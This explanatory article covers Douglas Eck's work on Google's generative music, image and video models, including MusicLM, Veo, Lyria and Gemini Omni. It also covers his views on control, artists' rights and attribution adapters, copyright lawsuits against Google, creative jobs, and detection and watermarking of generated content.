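Eck presented MusicLM (2023) as an answer to an old trade-off, in which WaveNet sounded better but OpenAI's Jukebox stayed coherent for longer. MusicLM again works on tokens, which a neural network called SoundStream produces by compressing a recording, much as an MP3 encoder shrinks a file. SoundStream can also turn a sequence of tokens back into sound, so a language model only has to predict the tokens.

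Suppose the balloon film needs a soundtrack, and the prompt is "a slow waltz on the accordion". The link between those words and any sound comes from MuLan, a pair of networks that place text and audio in one shared space. One network turns a clip into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a description, and training pulls matching pairs together. In the usual form of this training, the computer scores a clip a against every description t in a batch and works out the share of the right one:

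share = exp(a · t_right) / sum of exp(a · t) over all descriptions

If the accordion clip scores 3 with its own description and 1 and 0 with two wrong ones, the right description has a share of 84%, and training adjusts both networks to push that towards 100%. (Real systems also scale the scores.) After training, a description and a recording of the same kind of music lie close together, so a user can steer MusicLM with either, for example by typing a request for a waltz or playing one.

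The results in 2023 were uneven, and Eck admitted to audible flaws. After playing a clip whose prompt had asked for a memorable saxophone solo, he conceded that the solo wasn't really memorable. A related system, SingSong, built an accompaniment around a singer's voice, which he described as karaoke in reverse.

### Veo, Lyria, Nano Banana and Gemini Omni

These research systems led to products within a year. At I/O in May 2024, according to a transcript on the note-taking site Coconote, Eck presented the image generator Imagen 3 and Music AI Sandbox, a set of tools for professional musicians that Google built with YouTube. He said that independent evaluators preferred Imagen 3 to other popular models, but gave no figures. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, presented the video model Veo.

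Google's *New generative media models and tools, built with and for creators*, the announcement from the same day, lists Imagen Video and Phenaki among the seven earlier models that Veo built on, so Veo drew on work that Eck had shown as research in 2023. Veo made 1080p video that could run longer than a minute. Google attributed the improvement to "architecture, scaling laws and other novel techniques", which is much less detail than Eck had given his students about Phenaki. The announcement also introduced Lyria as Google's most advanced music model.

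Veo 3, Imagen 4 and wider access to Lyria 2 followed a year later. A DeepMind vice-president, not Eck, announced them in *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools* (Collins, 2025). By November 2026 Google DeepMind was offering Veo for video with sound, Lyria for music and Nano Banana for making and editing detailed images.

Gemini Omni, which Hassabis unveiled in May 2026, is meant to bring these abilities together. Users can combine text, images, audio and video as input, then edit the result through conversation. For the balloon film, they could supply a photograph of a real redwood, then ask for a red balloon instead. The first version, Omni Flash, produced only video, but Google promised in *Introducing Gemini Omni* to add image and audio output later. ETtoday's *Gemini Omni登場！主打「萬物生成」、影片生成支援語音互動編輯* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the launch, cautioned that Veo had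 looked better in Google's demonstrations the year before than when ordinary people used it.

Eck has promoted Omni, but that doesn't mean he invented it. For Google's blog, Lanquist (2026) interviewed a research scientist, a product manager and a research engineer who work on the model.

### Control before image quality

Eck's public contribution is an argument about what such models are for. In 2023 he showed an audience a row of generated pictures from different years. He said the 2019 images were already quite good, but nobody could tell the model what to make, so finding a cute dog in a sushi house would have meant searching it for hundreds of years. Text prompts changed that, and he expected much of the remaining research to be about better ways for people to state what they want.

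By 2026 Eck no longer thought prompts were enough. He told Think with Google that for a creator, "control is more important than pixel quality, resolution, or lighting". His main example was *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, an animated short about a woman kept awake by noise, which Connie He, formerly of Pixar, directed with Google DeepMind researchers. Think with Google is Google's marketing publication, and the interview ends with a call for marketers to get involved, but parts of Eck's account can be checked against two others.

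Eck said that He scanned her own paintings and that the team used them to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model a little further on a few new examples. The model picked up the paintings' perfectly straight lines as well as their colour and texture. Most video models learn from camera footage, in which lenses bend straight lines slightly, but when the team asked this one for a barbell, which was not in the paintings, it came out straight. The heroine's ponytail also had to stay visible whichever way she turned, and the model moved it around her head accordingly.

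Google's *How animators and AI researchers made 'Dear Upstairs Neighbors'*, from January 2026, supports most of this. It describes the hair as a poof and a messy bun that must always show in the outline of the head, which no solid 3D model can do from every angle. But it credits the paintings to the production designer, Yingzong Xin, so the AI model was probably trained on her work rather than the director's. The barbell is also less impressive than Eck made it sound. He called it very difficult in traditional computer graphics, but a virtual camera doesn't bend anything unless animators add lens distortion. The difficulty was in getting straight lines from a model trained on camera footage.

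Fine-tuning gave the team the look they wanted but not the movement. From text prompts, the tuned Veo produced scenes with a recognizable heroine but random, often bizarre movement. The animators therefore made rough versions of the shots in their usual 2D and 3D programs, and the models repainted them in the film's style while following the motion. No final shot was generated in one step. The team reviewed shots daily, and the researchers built tools for redoing one region of a picture without changing the rest.

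This is good evidence for Eck's argument, since a model that made attractive pictures was no use until someone could direct it. It does little to support the other advantage he described to marketers, which was getting results in minutes instead of waiting a month for an effects shot. In No Film School's *Exploring the Hybrid AI and Animation Workflow Behind This Standout Short*, He said that "the goal was never to save time". Much of the control came from animators working by hand and from researchers who could build a new tool when a shot needed one, and few filmmakers have either.

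### Agents, world models and the stage

Eck told Think with Google that the major research challenge with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, is getting them to cooperate. He compared groups of them to seven-year-olds playing soccer, who all run at the ball. In an advertising campaign, he suggested, one agent might stand in for the client, another protect the brand and a third adapt the material to each region. His Google Research list includes a 2021 experiment that rewarded agents for paying attention to the same things as one another, which improved their performance on tasks that needed coordination.

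He also wants world models, which predict how surroundings change and respond to action, to be accurate "down to the millimeter or the micron", so that robots can build houses and work in factories. The model's best effect in the film was to move a woman's hair in a way that no solid object could. An animator wanted that movement, but it would be a serious fault in a world model used by a robot.

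In the arts, Eck hopes for a live show in which a musician or actor controls the whole room with voice and emotion during the performance. Google has already worked on a version of *The Wizard of Oz* for Sphere, the Las Vegas venue with a giant wraparound screen. Unlike a film, which can be rendered in advance, a live show would have to respond to the performer immediately. Even Magenta's fastest model is still too slow for playing the drums.

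## What has Eck said about artists' rights, jobs and the release of generative models?

Eck gave his fullest account of these subjects in an August 2023 lecture, when Google was still holding back much of its work on images and video. He returned to some of them in a podcast, probably recorded in autumn 2025, and in a 2026 interview with Think with Google. By then Google was releasing new models every few months and defending itself in court over the material it had trained them on.

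### Artists' work as training data

While explaining in the lecture how Imagen enlarges its pictures, Eck paused to describe how this ability had affected artists. He said musicians had known for years not to put full-length MP3s on their websites for free. Painters and illustrators did post their work, but as small images, which seemed harmless because a postcard-sized file was too small to hang on a wall. A model that can learn from those files and enlarge its own output removes that protection.

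Eck recalled an article by the journalist Rachel Metz about an artist in Oregon whose work was in the training data for Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. People could check this because Stability had published which datasets it used. As Eck remembered it, the artist was more shocked than angry when she saw pictures in her style, and she asked Metz to confirm that they looked like hers. He called this a "failure mode" and said a model shouldn't take work that people are trying to sell and generate new versions of it without attribution, meaning a record of whose work shaped the result. Someone had to build a market in which artists could be paid, he said, and until then "we should just not train on commercial art".

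Eck already held part of this view in 2017. In a talk that year, according to notes on Joho the Blog, he urged researchers to get artists to share their data and to work with them.

### An adapter for each artist

Eck's suggested remedy was to keep each artist's influence in a separate add-on called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, W. Instead of changing W, a company can train a small correction to it:

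new weights = W + s × B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. s sets the strength of the correction, and when it is zero the original model runs unchanged.

Suppose an illustrator supplies fifty pictures and the company trains an adapter on those alone. When a film-maker who wants her style switches the adapter on, the system logs the choice and the illustrator earns a fee. If he adds a second artist's adapter, the log lists both. Eck wanted to record whose work was present and avoid "fancy pixel-level attribution math", so a flat fee per use would fit his idea best. Dividing the money by each adapter's strength setting may be less fair than it looks, because an adapter at half strength can change a picture more than another at full strength.

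The scheme fails if the base model has already learned the illustrator's style. The film-maker can then type her name with the adapter off and get much the same picture, but the use isn't logged and the illustrator earns nothing. Eck suggested the ban on commercial art as something to do "in the meantime", but the adapter scheme would require it permanently, or at least for every artist who expects to be paid through an adapter. A company could test for the problem by setting s to zero and prompting the model for her style.

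Even a base model not trained on the artist's pictures might come close to her style, either because it had learned from her imitators or because a user described her brushwork. Somebody else could also train an adapter on her pictures and collect the fees, and Eck conceded that copycats would try to game any such market. Anyone who has the model's weights can also permanently merge an adapter into them by adding B × A to W, which leaves no separate adapter whose use can be logged.

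Google has come closest to Eck's idea with *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, an animated short. Researchers fine-tuned a model for the film on paintings by a member of its creative team. But the base model was a version of Veo, whose training data is in dispute.

An audience member at the lecture pointed out that some artists were delighted to have AI copy their style and had offered to share the profits. Eck agreed that opinion was divided. His biggest fear was a repeat of music streaming. He said the record labels had resisted for so long that file-sharing services, and later Spotify, went ahead without them. But Spotify launched with licences from the major labels, so it is a better precedent for getting permission first than for building the product and paying afterwards.

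### What Google has trained on

In an undated policy statement, *A practical approach to creative content and AI training*, Google calls training on the open web a fair use under US copyright law, which would mean that it needs no permission. This defence does not depend on Google having avoided commercial art. Google recommends letting websites opt out and filtering outputs that are too close to an existing work. It also mentions agreements with "several publishers for broad data rights", without naming them.

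YouTube creators have less choice than website owners. In June 2025 Google confirmed that it used YouTube videos to train its models, including Veo 3, and TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'* reported that creators could not opt out. CNBC's *Creators say they didn't know Google uses YouTube to train AI* (2025) reported that YouTube would not disclose which of its 20 billion videos it used, or how many. One percent of them would come to 2.3 billion minutes. A spokesperson told CNBC that YouTube had always used its content to improve its products and had invested in protecting creators' image and likeness. That protection covers a creator's face and voice, but Eck's Oregon artist was worried about her work. She could look up whether her pictures were in the training data, which a YouTube creator cannot do.

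Visual artists and authors are suing Google in California over Gemini and Imagen. In their consolidated complaint, hosted by BFA Law, they accuse the company of copying millions of registered works. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI copyright cases, reports that Judge Eumi Lee let infringement claims over several named models go ahead and dismissed others. One surviving claim concerns PaLM, the language model whose paper Eck co-wrote. At a hearing in February 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent everyone in their position. Miller (2026), in *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case*, reports that Google replied that it had acquired the books and images legitimately and that its many existing licences make it hard to treat all the owners alike.

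The dispute closest to Eck's own field began in March 2026, when a group of independent musicians sued Google over Lyria 3. They allege that Google used 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music without permission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists' Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026). In June, Google asked the court to dismiss the case. Its main argument, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists' Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit*, is that the musicians gave permission when they uploaded songs and accepted YouTube's terms, which license YouTube and its affiliates to reproduce the songs and "prepare derivative works". Google also argued that the musicians had not identified any output that infringed their rights.

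Eck told his 2023 audience that Google was filtering copyrighted audio out of its training data, and that YouTube gave it the means to do this. The lawsuit doesn't prove him wrong. At this stage a judge asks whether the musicians would have a case if their allegations were true, so Google doesn't need to reveal what it trained on. Google also refused to tell reporters whether it trains Lyria on YouTube videos, according to Ferra.ru's *Google использовала песни с YouTube для обучения ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a report in The Verge. But if Google still filters out copyrighted recordings, it could more simply say so publicly than point to the terms of service.

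Two details of Google's motion bear on Eck's work. The musicians claim that Google extracted "voiceprints" from their singing, and Google responds that Magenta RealTime, which shares Lyria's architecture, contains none. That is weak evidence, because Magenta trained the first version of that model mostly on instrumental music, while Lyria 3 generates vocals. Google also cites the musicians' own allegation that the first step of Lyria's training removed information identifying the artist. This may help Google on the voiceprint claim, but if the allegation is true, the company discarded the information that Eck's attribution records would need.

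Large rights holders have more leverage. Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025, after talks that its chief executive, Bob Iger, called fruitless. Google took down dozens of AI videos, according to Gizmodo's *Google Has Taken Down AI-Generated Content Following Disney's Cease and Desist*, and by February 2026 Gemini was refusing requests for Disney characters. The refusals limit what users can make but don't undo any training. In the same week as its letter, Disney announced a deal to license its characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in the company. The two companies dropped the deal in March 2026, when OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora.

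The closest thing to the market Eck wanted is developing elsewhere. In October 2025, Universal Music Group settled its lawsuit against the AI music company Udio, and the two agreed to build a licensed platform. Warner Music Group settled too. These deals are between companies, so how much musicians gain will depend on their contracts with the labels.

### Slow releases, then fast ones

Eck said in 2023 that Google had been "really conservative" about launching image generators. This caution had led four members of the Imagen team to leave and found a startup. Eck had talked to all of them and said they wanted to see their work out in the world, not to make a fortune. He sometimes found the slowness hard but was also glad of it. He said Google was cautious because big companies attract lawsuits, but also because his colleagues cared about the ethics and didn't feel that they "had the right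 story around the data sets".

Someone in the audience asked whether less careful competitors would now force Google to release things too. Eck called the situation "messy" and admitted to some urgency, especially over search.

The questioner had a point, since Google announced Veo in May 2024, Veo 2 that December and Veo 3 the following May. Lyria 3 reached the Gemini app in February 2026, and Gemini Omni followed in May. Some launches were still gradual. Fortune (2024) found that ImageFX, a Google image tool, was unavailable in Germany when Veo 2 came out, though a spokesperson denied that this was related to the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to summarise the copyrighted material they train on. Filters and other safeguards may well have improved enough to justify a faster pace. The problem with data sets that Eck gave as a reason to wait is harder to dismiss, because Google is still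 arguing about it in court.

Eck was unusually frank for a senior employee about whether the public should trust companies like his. He didn't think anyone from a company should stand up "with a straight face" and tell people not to worry. He would have been happy for governments to control the markets he had in mind, or for groups of companies or academics to help run them, and he hoped that large companies would work with governments on regulation. He also defended Google, saying that it had written principles and that anyone there who started poking around in private data would soon lose their job. That may be true, but it concerns privacy rather than copyright. A painting on a public website isn't private but can still be under copyright, and Google told Disney that it builds its AI from "public data from the open web".

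In the newest lawsuit, filed on 11 November 2026, shareholder Phil Rosen sued the leaders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, on the company's behalf. He alleges that they let Google train AI on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices while telling investors about "responsible AI", according to *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026). He wants a court to change how the board oversees copyright and privacy. No court has ruled on his claims, and Alphabet had not responded by the end of November.

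### The avalanche

Eck compares technical change to an avalanche. If it comes down on Wednesday, hikers who crossed the mountain on Tuesday are fine, and those who set out on Thursday probably are too. The people in danger are those on the slope at the time, by which he means mid- or late-career workers. In 2023 he gave the example of Norma Talmadge, a silent-film star whose voice, in one film historian's view, didn't suit her looks once films had sound. He said people have to keep moving to survive, because the snow sets like concrete around anyone who stops.

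He used the comparison again with Melinda Rothouse on the podcast *Artificial Intelligence and Creativity* in about autumn 2025. Even in the creative industries, he told her, "there are jobs that won't exist in five years". He expected the disruption to be manageable, because people who no longer have one problem to solve move on to another. He didn't want to return to a time when most Americans farmed, or when offices had whole floors of typists, but he acknowledged that life became very difficult for many people who had to leave the land for the cities.

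The point about age has some merit. Eck told Rothouse that people early in their creative lives look harder for new tools because they haven't yet settled on a way of working. But a junior illustrator who lives on routine commissions may be just as much at risk of losing work as an older one with a reputation and regular clients. It is also unclear when illustrators would have to adapt. Sound arrived in film once, whereas Google alone has announced a new or upgraded video model roughly every six months to a year since 2024, so an illustrator who learns this year's tool may have to start again with the next.

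The comparison also makes the change sound like a natural event that nobody controls. But Eck's group helps to decide which tools are released and when, as he recognised in 2023 when he said that it was thinking about how to release tools that create more opportunities than they close off. Most of his advice is still for the people affected by the change.

Current evidence on creative work is too thin to show whether Eck is right about who is harmed. The American actors' and screenwriters' unions have pushed for federal protections because many in the industry fear that AI will replace them, according to an IT Brief New Zealand report on a Google DeepMind film partnership. At an OpenAI forum in July 2026, a researcher named Zhang said creative roles were shifting towards direction and orchestration, which is close to what Eck says about film-making. Both views are plausible, but neither comes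 with a count of jobs lost or gained, and OpenAI sells the tools in question.

### Should creativity be hard?

In 2026 an interviewer for Think with Google asked Eck whether simpler controls were democratising creativity. He said he wanted to democratise access to tools, which he considered different. "Creativity should be hard," he said, and making it easy "is exactly what leads to AI slop", meaning mass-produced, low-quality AI content.

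Eck told Rothouse that filming a car chase in the desert, for example, costs a great deal, so video models let people show ideas that they could never have afforded to shoot. A musician needs much less help, since a good guitar costs far less than a film crew. Eck plays acoustic guitar and piano and doesn't use AI tools much in his music. He remembered a conductor who assumed that he wanted everyone to use AI, and asked why an excellent oboist would need it.

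But a tool that makes good videos cheaper to produce also makes bad ones cheaper. Zhang warned at the OpenAI forum that faster production can flood the market with generic work. This can happen even if good ideas remain as hard to come up with as before. Google's own products also blur Eck's distinction. Its lawyers say Lyria "democratizes access to the recording studio", but Lyria 3 launched as a feature that turns a text prompt or a picture into a 30-second song with lyrics and vocals. That goes well beyond studio access, because users don't have to write or sing anything.

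Eck expects audiences to deal with AI slop themselves. He compared slop to the thousands of photos people took when they first had smartphones, before they learned to share only a few, and said society was building up an "immune response" to AI writing in the same way. Readers may well learn to skip what bores them, but that won't do much to help an illustrator whose clients decide that a generic AI image is good enough.

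Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who left Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, objects to the way companies make these tools. In his October 2024 talk *How AI Models Steal Creative Work*, he said that AI companies need people, computing power and data, and that they spend vast sums on the first two but expect to get the data for free. On this view, cheap access for some people depends on unpaid work by others. Eck's 2023 position answers much of this objection, since he wanted artists to be paid and commercial art to be left alone until then. When he argued for access to an audience of marketers in 2026, he did not mention payment.

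### Filters, detection and watermarks

Eck prefers too much caution about harmful content to too little. He told Rothouse that developers first train a model to avoid such material and then add a filter that checks each output before the user sees it. These filters sometimes block innocent requests, as Eck found when he tried to make a joke picture of a mushroom. He said that making child abuse images must be a felony, and that companies should not build tools that enable it.

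*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2020), an older paper Eck co-wrote, examined whether people can recognise generated text. It compared three ways of choosing each next word from a language model's predictions. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 50%, "ball" 30% and "car" 15%, and thousands of unlikely words share the remaining 5%. Untruncated sampling draws from the whole list, so about one word in twenty is an unlikely one. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of words. With k set to 2, only "cat" and "ball" remain, at 62.5% and 37.5%. Nucleus sampling keeps the most likely words until their combined probability reaches a set total, and at 95% it would keep all three.

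Cutting off the unlikely words makes the text read better but leaves a statistical trace, because people do sometimes use unlikely words. According to the abstract on Eck's Google Research profile, improvements in these methods had mostly helped the text fool people, while making it easier for software to detect. Both people and software were better at detecting generated text in longer passages, but passages of several sentences still fooled expert raters over 30% of the time. That figure is for the models of 2020, which were far weaker than today's.

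A watermark is a trace added on purpose. In text, for example, a secret key can influence the choice between words that are about equally good, and software with the key can later count how often the favoured words appear. Google has a watermarking tool called SynthID and is on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where a piece of media came from. Google says in its policy statement that such information can reduce the risk of deception about who made something. A SynthID mark can show that a picture came from a model that uses SynthID, but not whose pictures the model learned from, so it doesn't help the artist in Oregon.

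### Wider risks from AI

Eck does not appear to have a developed public position on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. He told Rothouse, speaking for himself and not for Google, that he is "not a techno-utopian". He ranked climate change as the world's biggest problem, or perhaps second to political stability. He said society should start from a list of such problems and use AI wherever it helps, even if it solves only 5% of a problem. He said planners in the 1940s and 1950s made the mistake of starting from the technology when they designed cities for cars.

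The dangers from AI that he did discuss concerned everyday life. He worried that children would let chatbots do their homework and never learn to think critically. People's emotional attachments to chatbots made him "really nervous". He acknowledged that a chatbot might help a lonely old person, but he wanted much more research before anyone tried to replace human company.
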